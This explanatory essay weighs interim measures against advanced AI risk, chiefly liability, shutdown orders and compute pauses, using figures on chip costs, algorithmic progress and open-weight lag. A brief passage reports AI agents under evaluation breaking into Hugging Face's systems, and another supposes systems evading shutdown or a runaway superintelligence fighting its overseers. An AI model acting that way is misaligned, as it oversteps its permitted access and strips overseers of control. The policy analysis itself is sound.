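# Interim and durable measures against advanced AI risk: liability, shutdown powers and pauses

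## What makes a measure interim or durable

An interim measure against AI risk is one that its supporters expect to work for a limited time and adopt to gain time for something better. Examples include liability rules that make developers pay for harm, government powers to order a model shut down, and limits on the world's supply of computing power. A durable measure keeps working as AI gets cheaper, spreads and becomes more capable. The distinction matters because if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, and lasting protections take longer than that to build, governments and companies have to work out what they can do now and what must follow before the early measures stop working.

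People disagree about how near the danger is. In his late-November essay *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) described two camps. One expects AI to bring a change as large as the industrial revolution or the internet, but not yet to replace everything people do. The other thinks that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and that security and political problems will arrive well before society has adapted to them. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his own views. Interim measures mainly respond to the second camp's fears, though they would affect the first camp too.

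### Compute, frontier developers, open weights and loss of control

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes in the term the specialised chips and the software and infrastructure they need. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a model's internal connections, called weights, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. The finished model then uses compute every time it answers a question or carries out a task, a stage called inference. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes compute attractive to regulate, since large stocks of chips are expensive and hard to hide.

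Legislation uses different thresholds to define a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies whose models take more than 10^26 floating-point operations to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and ten thousand chips each performing 10^15 of them a second would reach the threshold in about four months. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, uses dollar thresholds. Training must cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

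Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so anyone can download and run them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Official definitions vary in strictness. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that SB 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should report,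 and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk.

The other harm at issue is large-scale misuse, in which people use AI to mount cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The evidence on loss of control has changed quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. But people stopped the incident, and the Panel does not predict a severe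 loss of control.

### How a measure stops working

Measures become less effective for different reasons. As AI gets cheaper, a rule that applies only to expensive projects covers fewer of the dangerous ones. As AI spreads, a measure that depends on finding a responsible company becomes harder to apply, because there are more parties to find and some are abroad or anonymous. Growing capability is harder to plan for. The UN Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. For example, a shutdown procedure may stop working once a system tries to avoid it.

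Secure software is closer to a durable measure. Once a hospital fixes a flaw in its network, no attacker can use that flaw, whether the attacker's model runs in a data centre or on a laptop. The hospital still has to keep up with attackers who find new flaws, so a durable measure can need continuing work. A law with no end date can still be interim in practice, because changes in the technology can make it ineffective.

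### Buterin's two stopgaps

The best-known argument that pairs interim measures in this way answers a criticism. In 2023 Buterin proposed that people speed up defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones, without concentrating power. He calls this d/acc, roughly "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that half a century would be enough time to build good defences, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, responded by asking what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time perhaps as short as five years.

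He is generally wary of delay. In the same essay, he calls the costs of slowing technology "hard to overstate" and warns that when some hold back, whoever cheats gets ahead. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%. So he looked for measures that would do little damage if the danger turned out to be remote.

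Buterin began by criticizing existing proposals, mainly SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. It would have required safety testing from developers who spent over $100 million on training a model, or over $10 million on adapting one. Buterin had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, because those thresholds exempted all but the most powerful models. Looking back, he thought the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation". In statistics, an overfitted model matches the data used to build it but fails on new data. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, a seventeenth of the training threshold. With OpenAI's o1 and similar models, costs were also shifting from training to inference, which a test of training cost does not count.

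The objection is strong, but accepting it has a drawback. A threshold that spares small developers will also miss a small developer with a dangerous model, while a rule with no threshold burdens everyone. Legislators have so far preferred to keep a threshold. The Kill Switch Act, introduced a year and a half after Buterin's essay, has the same $100 million figure, and its revenue test would exclude a model that its developer gives away, however capable the model is.

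Buterin also complained that governments that regulate AI will by default exempt their own militaries and the companies that work closely with them. He considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin's first choice was liability, under which whoever causes legally actionable damage can be sued for it. Whether users, developers or others should be liable is a separate question. Liability does not depend on a training method or a price, so less of it can go out of date. Buterin concedes that it does not solve the military problem.

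If something more "muscular" proved necessary, he would add a soft pause, which would cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical time. The cut would apply to industrial AI hardware and not to consumer devices. He wants the ability to do this in place beforehand, for use if AI close to superintelligence begins to act in ways that risk catastrophic damage.

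A limit on compute, like the thresholds Buterin criticizes, assumes that compute will go on mattering. Buterin replies that the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations, especially in the early versions of each new approach. Unlike those thresholds, a limit on running chips applies to both training and inference, so developers can't evade it by shifting from one to the other.

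The value of a pause depends on what people do with it. Buterin suggests that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of work under complacency, though this is a guess. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay opposed to slowing AI, argues that supporters of a slowdown never explain why it would produce more care or better decisions. That criticism is fair against a bare delay but has less force against one with specific work planned, such as repairing vulnerable systems, so the follow-up matters about as much as the stopgap.

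Buterin calls both of his measures "temporary stopgaps" because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do now. He gives this as a rule of thumb, without deriving it.

A soft pause depends on dangerous AI needing industrial hardware, so it fails once ordinary computers are enough. Liability has no such technical limit, and courts will still be awarding damages in ten years. But it weakens if an anonymous person with a laptop can cause a catastrophe, because there may be nobody to sue who could pay. Even then, liability can have lasting effects, since a firm that fears a lawsuit has a reason to secure its systems, and those systems stay more secure afterwards.

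Buterin's later writing puts more weight on durable measures. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his November 2026 essay as favouring public access to models, together with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. This is in some tension with his stopgaps. Open access gives more people defensive tools, but it also brings forward the time when there is no company or data centre left to regulate.

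### Distraction and premature burden

Some people would object that stopgaps ask for too little. They would argue that if superintelligence is too dangerous to build, the remedy is a lasting ban or a treaty, and that working on liability rules takes legislators' time away from negotiating one. A government with a shutdown law can also tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. Bengio and colleagues give this worry some support by warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, Bengio also said that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and extra time is not much use to companies that have no solution to finish.

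A treaty takes time to negotiate, and something has to apply in the meantime. A stopgap can compete with a treaty or prepare for one, depending on its design. For instance, a register of where large AI chips are would support a temporary pause and also help inspectors enforce a permanent limit. People who prefer broad agreement can still support lesser steps. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, whose first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and whose second is a pause among the companies most concerned with safety.

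The opposite objection is that stopgaps burden a useful technology before anyone has shown that it will do the harm they are meant to prevent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress now depends on a momentum of investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would therefore probably become an "AI winter", a long slump in funding during which the field would advance only through gradual improvements in chips. Buterin's partial answer is that the ability to pause does little harm to developers until somebody uses it. But investors look ahead, and if they are as easily frightened as wolajacy believes, the existence of a pause button could raise the cost of building AI years before anyone pressed it.

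Much of this dispute is about probabilities. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a discussion of one far-reaching proposal, Zvi Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon but says that anyone who doesn't should reject the plan and anything like it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, made a similar point with rough numbers. He said that if the chance of AI escaping human control is one in a thousand, the benefits of going faster far outweigh the risk, and if it is one in two, carrying on as now would be crazy. He found the answer unclear between 1 and 10%, where he and Buterin both roughly stood. In that range, the burden of a measure matters a great deal, and the case is stronger for one that imposes little until something goes wrong.

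### The measures compared

Besides liability and the soft pause, two other stopgaps have active supporters. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. A company could also pause on its own. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional version in which one developer halts its work on more capable models and resumes if the others do not follow. The last row of the table gives a durable measure for comparison.

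| Measure | Who acts | How fast it works | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Injured parties and courts | Years for a lawsuit; sooner if the fear of one changes what developers do | Militaries; anyone who cannot pay or whom nobody can identify |
| Shutdown order | A government, through the company that runs the model | Quickly after the order, though the US bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident | Downloaded copies of open-weight models; under the US bill, systems that a company does not offer to others |
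| Soft pause | Governments and international bodies | About a week in Buterin's design, but only after manufacturers have built the controls into new chips | Consumer hardware; older chips without the controls |
| Company pause | One developer, or several by agreement | At once, for the company's own work | Rivals that carry on; models already in use |
| Hardened infrastructure (durable) | Owners of networks, laboratories and other critical systems | Slowly, one system at a time | Harms that need no break-in, such as mass persuasion |

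## How long a stopgap can hold

A measure aimed at a few large developers works only while those developers can do things that nobody else can. That period gets shorter as chips get cheaper, algorithms need less compute for the same result, and other companies build or release comparable models. The last of these currently matters most, because it takes months while the other two take years.

### Chips and algorithms

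The price of computing falls fairly slowly. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a dollar buys about 30% more AI chip performance each year, a rate at which a tenfold fall in price takes almost nine years. The quantity of chips grows much faster. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a 90% cut would return it only to its mid-2024 level, about two and a half years earlier, and developers would keep everything they have learned about algorithms since then. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and 10% to China, so a measure that both countries adopted would cover most of it.

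Algorithms improve faster than chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, draws on more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with Ho as lead author, found somewhat higher rates.

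Each year, chips deliver 30% more performance per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a given capability about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the training cost of a capability that takes $1 billion today would fall below the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold in under two years.

Individual models can get under a compute threshold sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or about an eleventh as many, and scored nearly the same on Epoch's capabilities index (148 against 150, well within the margin of error). Its training compute was about 6% of the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53.

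The elevenfold gain in six months does not establish a general rate. Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative. It also estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used almost eight times as much compute and scored slightly lower, so companies differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute, even at the same time. Followers can also save effort by studying the leader's published methods or training on its outputs. Whatever the reason a model needs less compute, a legal threshold based on compute will miss it if its training falls below the limit.

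### How far behind open-weight models are

Once somebody publishes the weights of a model as good as the leader's, restricting the leader no longer keeps that capability from anyone. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

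Most of the flagship releases Raschka lists were two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days, because the best open model falls a day further behind each day until a better one appears. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

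Other overall measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which openly favours open models, reports a lag of 4.4 months.

The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models to do well on them. If so, the overall indices make the gap look smaller than it is.

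Skill at cyberattacks is more relevant than a general score to the misuse that stopgaps are meant to prevent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with earlier closed models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It repeats the four-to-seven-month estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

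Whether open models' lag is shrinking depends on the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag peaking near 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and falling to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* places the smallest gap around DeepSeek-R1, a month after that peak. The two use different benchmarks, and a single strong release can close most of a gap at once. The figures support a planning range of roughly 2 to 10 months, with about half a year for cyberattacks, but not a confident forecast that the lag will go to zero.

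### The pace at the frontier

A lag in months doesn't show how far apart the models are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

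*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

If the length of tasks that models can handle grows tenfold a year, a four-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks a little over twice as long as the best open one can. When progress was slower, the same lag meant a smaller gap in capability.

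The exact numbers warrant caution. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks at the time were nearly too easy to distinguish the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless concluded that her January forecasts had been much too conservative. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked.

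Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more basic objection. He compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the forecast task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, because real work is messier than a benchmark. If Naam is right, dangerous abilities will become useful in practice later than the charts suggest, and governments will have more time to prepare. But the interval between leaders and followers would not necessarily be longer.

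### Five years from supercomputer to laptop

Buterin's rule of thumb is that a laptop can do in five years what a supercomputer does now. For running a finished model, five years is far too long an estimate. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, a result listed in its *Open-weight models*.

Caution is needed here too, because a gaming card is more powerful than an ordinary laptop, and small models may do better on benchmarks than in use. A single card also runs only a few copies of a model at a time, so running thousands of AI agents at once still takes a data centre or a great many stolen computers.

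Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate. A fast consumer card sustains very roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would need over 6,000 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve 30% a year, the training time would fall about 900-fold in five years, to about seven years of continuous computing. On these assumptions, Buterin's five years is too short for training a model from scratch on a consumer card.

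Few people need to train a leading model at home if they can download one. A limit on industrial chips could remain effective at restricting training and mass use for more than five years, even while people run individual copies of last year's best models on equipment it doesn't cover.

### How much time a cut in compute buys

Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for some dangerous capability by a factor of g every year. Just as developers could first reach that capability, governments cut the available compute by a factor of k. Developers then have to wait until the compute needed has also fallen by a factor of k. This takes t years, where g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g. If g = 3, a tenfold cut delays the capability by about 2.1 years and a hundredfold cut by about 4.2.

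The published rate of 2.8 from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives similar figures of 2.2 and 4.4 years. But their data end in 2023, and research has sped up since. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

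If algorithms everywhere were improving at twice the old speed, a threefold gain would take six months instead of a year. That would make g equal to 9 and halve the delay.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 2.8-fold | Central 2024 estimate | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
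| 5.3-fold | Fast end of the 2024 estimate | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 9-fold | Threefold rate at twice the speed | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |

METR's time-horizon trend does not belong in this table, although it is also a yearly rate. Better algorithms and more compute together make task lengths grow tenfold a year, whereas g covers only the compute needed for a fixed result.

The formula also gives the cut needed to hold a capability back for a chosen time. For two years, the cut must be ninefold if g is 3 and 81-fold if g is 9. These reductions, of 89% and just under 99%, are close to the two ends of the range Buterin proposed for his soft pause, though he doesn't explain how he chose it. If algorithms are now improving at the faster rate, a cut near the bottom of his range would stop holding the capability back halfway through a two-year pause.

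These estimates are rough and could be wrong in either direction. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and so do the AI systems that now do part of their work. A severe cut in compute would therefore slow the algorithmic progress that erodes the cut's effect. After a 99% cut, progress would probably fall below the ninefold rate, so the delay would be longer than estimated.

Other factors shorten the time a stopgap can hold. Chips already sold remain in use. If manufacturers started building controls into every new chip today, and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, uncontrolled chips would still make up about 16% of it in two years. The largest possible cut in compute would then be about sixfold, which gives a delay of 1.7 years at g = 3. A government could also gather the remaining compute into one project, and a reduction in the world total might hardly affect that project.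 A cut also cannot delay a capability that models with published weights already have.

The calculation leaves out one benefit that Buterin considers important and that would not depend on g. Compute determines when somebody can build an AI system, and also how many copies of it can run and how fast they work. He argues that having 10 to 100 times less compute could decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast-moving struggle against the people trying to stop it.

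### Better tools for defenders

Falling costs also help the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more people afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money, including those who spend the most. Large investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and can stay ahead while older ones spread. The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

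This matters for defence because a capability can be less dangerous by the time it becomes common. When criminals can download a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders may already have used a better one to find and fix the same flaws. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want the largest developers to test for new risks and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare before the capabilities become widely available.

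The argument works best where attack and defence are a contest of skill, and is weaker for biological weapons. A superior model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it, and an older model would remain just as useful to the attacker. The argument also depends on defenders being able to use the better model. A small hospital may have neither access to it nor staff who can act on its findings.

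Some stopgaps would reduce the defenders' advantage. If the leading companies paused alone, followers could catch up within months, given how far behind they are now. The followers might slow down too, to the extent that they learn from the leaders' models, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on those models.

### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval between leaders and followers an adaptation buffer. When a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability, only a few well-funded companies have it. Society then has a limited time to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widespread. Toner would rather use that time than try to stop the spread permanently, which would take increasingly intrusive controls as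 the necessary computing power became commonplace. AISI similarly describes the open-weight gap as "advance notice" of what will soon be available without safeguards.

A buffer of six or seven months may be too short. It is long enough to fix many software flaws, but replacing old equipment across a health service takes years. Fixes can also help attackers. In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Those users were exposed even though defenders had found the flaws first.

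That same month brought a surge of critical vulnerability reports that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But his best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairs behind the scenes, and he thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". We can't tell from the number of reports alone whether defenders are using the buffer well or whether it is running out.

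It is also hard to know when the buffer begins. A company may have a capability for months before it releases a model or tells anyone, and hospitals and governments can't use that time if they don't know about it. If someone steals the weights, the buffer can end without notice.

A stopgap could lengthen the time before a capability spreads beyond the leading developer. Two more years would be about four times the present lag in cyberattack skills. The delay would help mainly against misuse. If a frontier system escapes its operators' control, the harm starts with the leading developer, before the capability has spread.

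## How liability makes developers take more care

Liability, Buterin's first choice of stopgap, can help most while a few developers are still ahead of everyone else. A company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue, but much of the risk falls on other people, which economists call a negative externality. If the company expects to pay for the harm its model causes, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm.

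Governments can also tax a harmful activity, as many do with carbon emissions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that a tax would suit AI badly because nobody can say how much risk a given release adds, whereas economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. But when an AI system does serious harm, there is a fair chance of tracing the harm to the company responsible, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

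### From injury to damages

Tort law governs claims for harm. In the US and other common-law countries, judges have made most of it case by case, and it covers new technologies without a new statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company must take reasonable care not to injure anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are its customers.

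In one of their examples, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes extensive damage.

The owner of some of those machines can sue, because courts compensate damage to property as well as physical injury. She has to prove that the worm came from the company's laboratory. If the rule is negligence, she must also prove that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The court will hear experts and look at what other companies do. Ignoring a safety standard that most of the industry follows counts heavily against a defendant. If she wins, the company pays compensatory damages equal to her loss. It may also owe punitive damages, an extra sum that US courts usually reserve for malice or recklessness. Most claims settle before judgment, for an amount that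 depends on what each side expects a court to do.

Liability should improve safety before any lawsuit is filed. A company that foresees a lawsuit can compare the cost of better containment with the damages it would avoid. Weil stresses that companies respond to the expectation of liability, so the rule can work even if nobody sues, as long as developers believe that somebody would.

Prevention is also the main reason to have a liability system. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the legal process costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so Shavell concludes that society would do better to rely on insurance if liability made nobody more careful.

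### How much care is enough

The best-known test of reasonable care is the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 ruling by the US judge Learned Hand. In its modern form, it requires a precaution if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a developer can spend $300 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $1 billion to $500 million. Because that $500 million reduction exceeds the cost of the safeguards, a developer that goes without them is negligent. Spending another $400 million to halve the remaining risk would reduce expected harm by only $250 million, so the formula would not require it.

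Strict liability leads to the same decision by a different calculation. The table assumes that courts make no mistakes and that the developer can pay.

| | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguards | $0 | $300 million |
| Expected harm to others | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Developer's expected cost under negligence | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Developer's expected cost under strict liability | $1 billion | $800 million |

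The safeguards are the cheaper choice under both rules, and Shavell shows that this holds generally. A strictly liable developer wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, and so does society. Negligence gives the stronger incentive here because taking due care removes the liability altogether. The safeguards save the developer $700 million under negligence and $200 million under strict liability.

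Real courts make mistakes, and these can change the formula's result. If the chance of disaster was really 0.1% and the safeguards halved it, they would reduce expected harm by only $50 million, and a careful developer could reasonably have skipped them. Informed people disagree about the risk from AI by much more than a factor of ten. Developers who fear a wrong verdict may overspend on precautions or drop useful products. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) see this as a reason for governments to set safety standards in advance and to reduce or remove liability for firms that comply.

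### Negligence or strict liability

The two rules differ in who bears the $500 million of expected harm that remains after the developer has taken due care. Under negligence, the victims bear it, so a release that would earn the developer $600 million before the cost of safeguards is profitable, even though its full cost to society is $800 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears it and would hold back the release. Shavell concludes more generally that negligence produces the right amount of care but too much of the dangerous activity, and that the excess matters more when the remaining harm is large.

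Shavell adds that the same problem affects anything courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil argues that negligence liability only pushes developers to adopt established precautions, while making them pay for all the harm they cause also gives them a reason to invent better ones.

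Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they do, even though they collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the release in the example above would also bring $400 million in benefits to people who never pay the developer. It would then be worth $1 billion to society and cost $800 million, but strict liability would still stop it.

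Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to worsen developers' small decisions as well as their large ones. If a developer has to pay whenever its medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, it will train the chatbot to refuse questions it could usefully answer. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to refuse a particular question, and a subsidy precise enough to change that would be very hard to run.

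Ramakrishnan's argument is the more convincing one for everyday uses, but it is weaker for a capability such as designing new pathogens, where the possible harm is enormous and few members of the public would miss the benefits. Some writers would therefore extend to AI the strict liability that US law already applies to a few unusually dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can injure people however careful the crew is. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be hard to decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to qualify. A model that can attack a power grid is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is useful to both attackers and defenders. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case whether strict liability should apply,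 based on what kind of risk remains after due care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Under that test, the company behind an AI financial adviser should not have to cover clients' market losses.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about which harms negligence law can cover. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argued that a developer would not be liable for negligence when its model does harm in a way that current science cannot predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He searched for lawsuits in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. This gives his view some support, but the early lawsuits mostly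 concern chatbots and individual users, and a company facing a far larger claim might try other defences.

### Proving the cause

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was at fault, but must still prove that its AI system caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model was used.

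If the developer skipped a safety test, a victim suing for negligence must also show that the test would have prevented her injury, which is hard to trace through the inner workings of a model. Weil counts this difficulty in favour of strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks courts will adapt, because they have done so before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. A US appeals court went further in *Zuchowicz* (1998), holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

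Ramakrishnan would also make fault easier to prove. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability in the worst cases and leave developers some protection in other cases.

When victims can identify the injurer only some of the time, larger awards can make up for the cases in which the injurer pays nothing. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If victims trace one AI-assisted theft in five, each successful claim should bring five times the loss. The rule stops working as that probability approaches zero, because the awards become impossibly large.

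Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer has no record of what users do with them. Ramakrishnan observes that liability can therefore reward the riskier kind of release. A jury applying a negligence standard might at least find that publishing the weights was careless, but under strict liability the care behind that decision doesn't affect the verdict, so nothing offsets the advantage of having no record of use.

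### Who should pay

Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide what to do with an AI system, while the link between a model's training and its eventual use is often unclear. If users pay for the harm, they will prefer tools that respond closely to their instructions over autonomous systems that might do something they never wanted. Buterin also worries that if developers had to pay, they might stop publishing their models, demand proof of identity, monitor their customers or shut out whole countries.

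One objection to holding users liable is that many have little money and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company can pay something, so the company will want to offer products that are unlikely to get its customers sued. This is plausible for a bank that buys an AI system to handle payments, but it doesn't address terrorists, who cannot pay for a catastrophe and would not be deterred by a lawsuit. Buterin accepts that somebody with enough resources must also have a reason to take care.

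Liability could fall on deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, since they can watch for misuse and turn customers away. An open-weight model may have no deployer, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed. Even so, if open models keep their present lag, they would match each new closed model within months, and there might be no deployer to hold liable for them.

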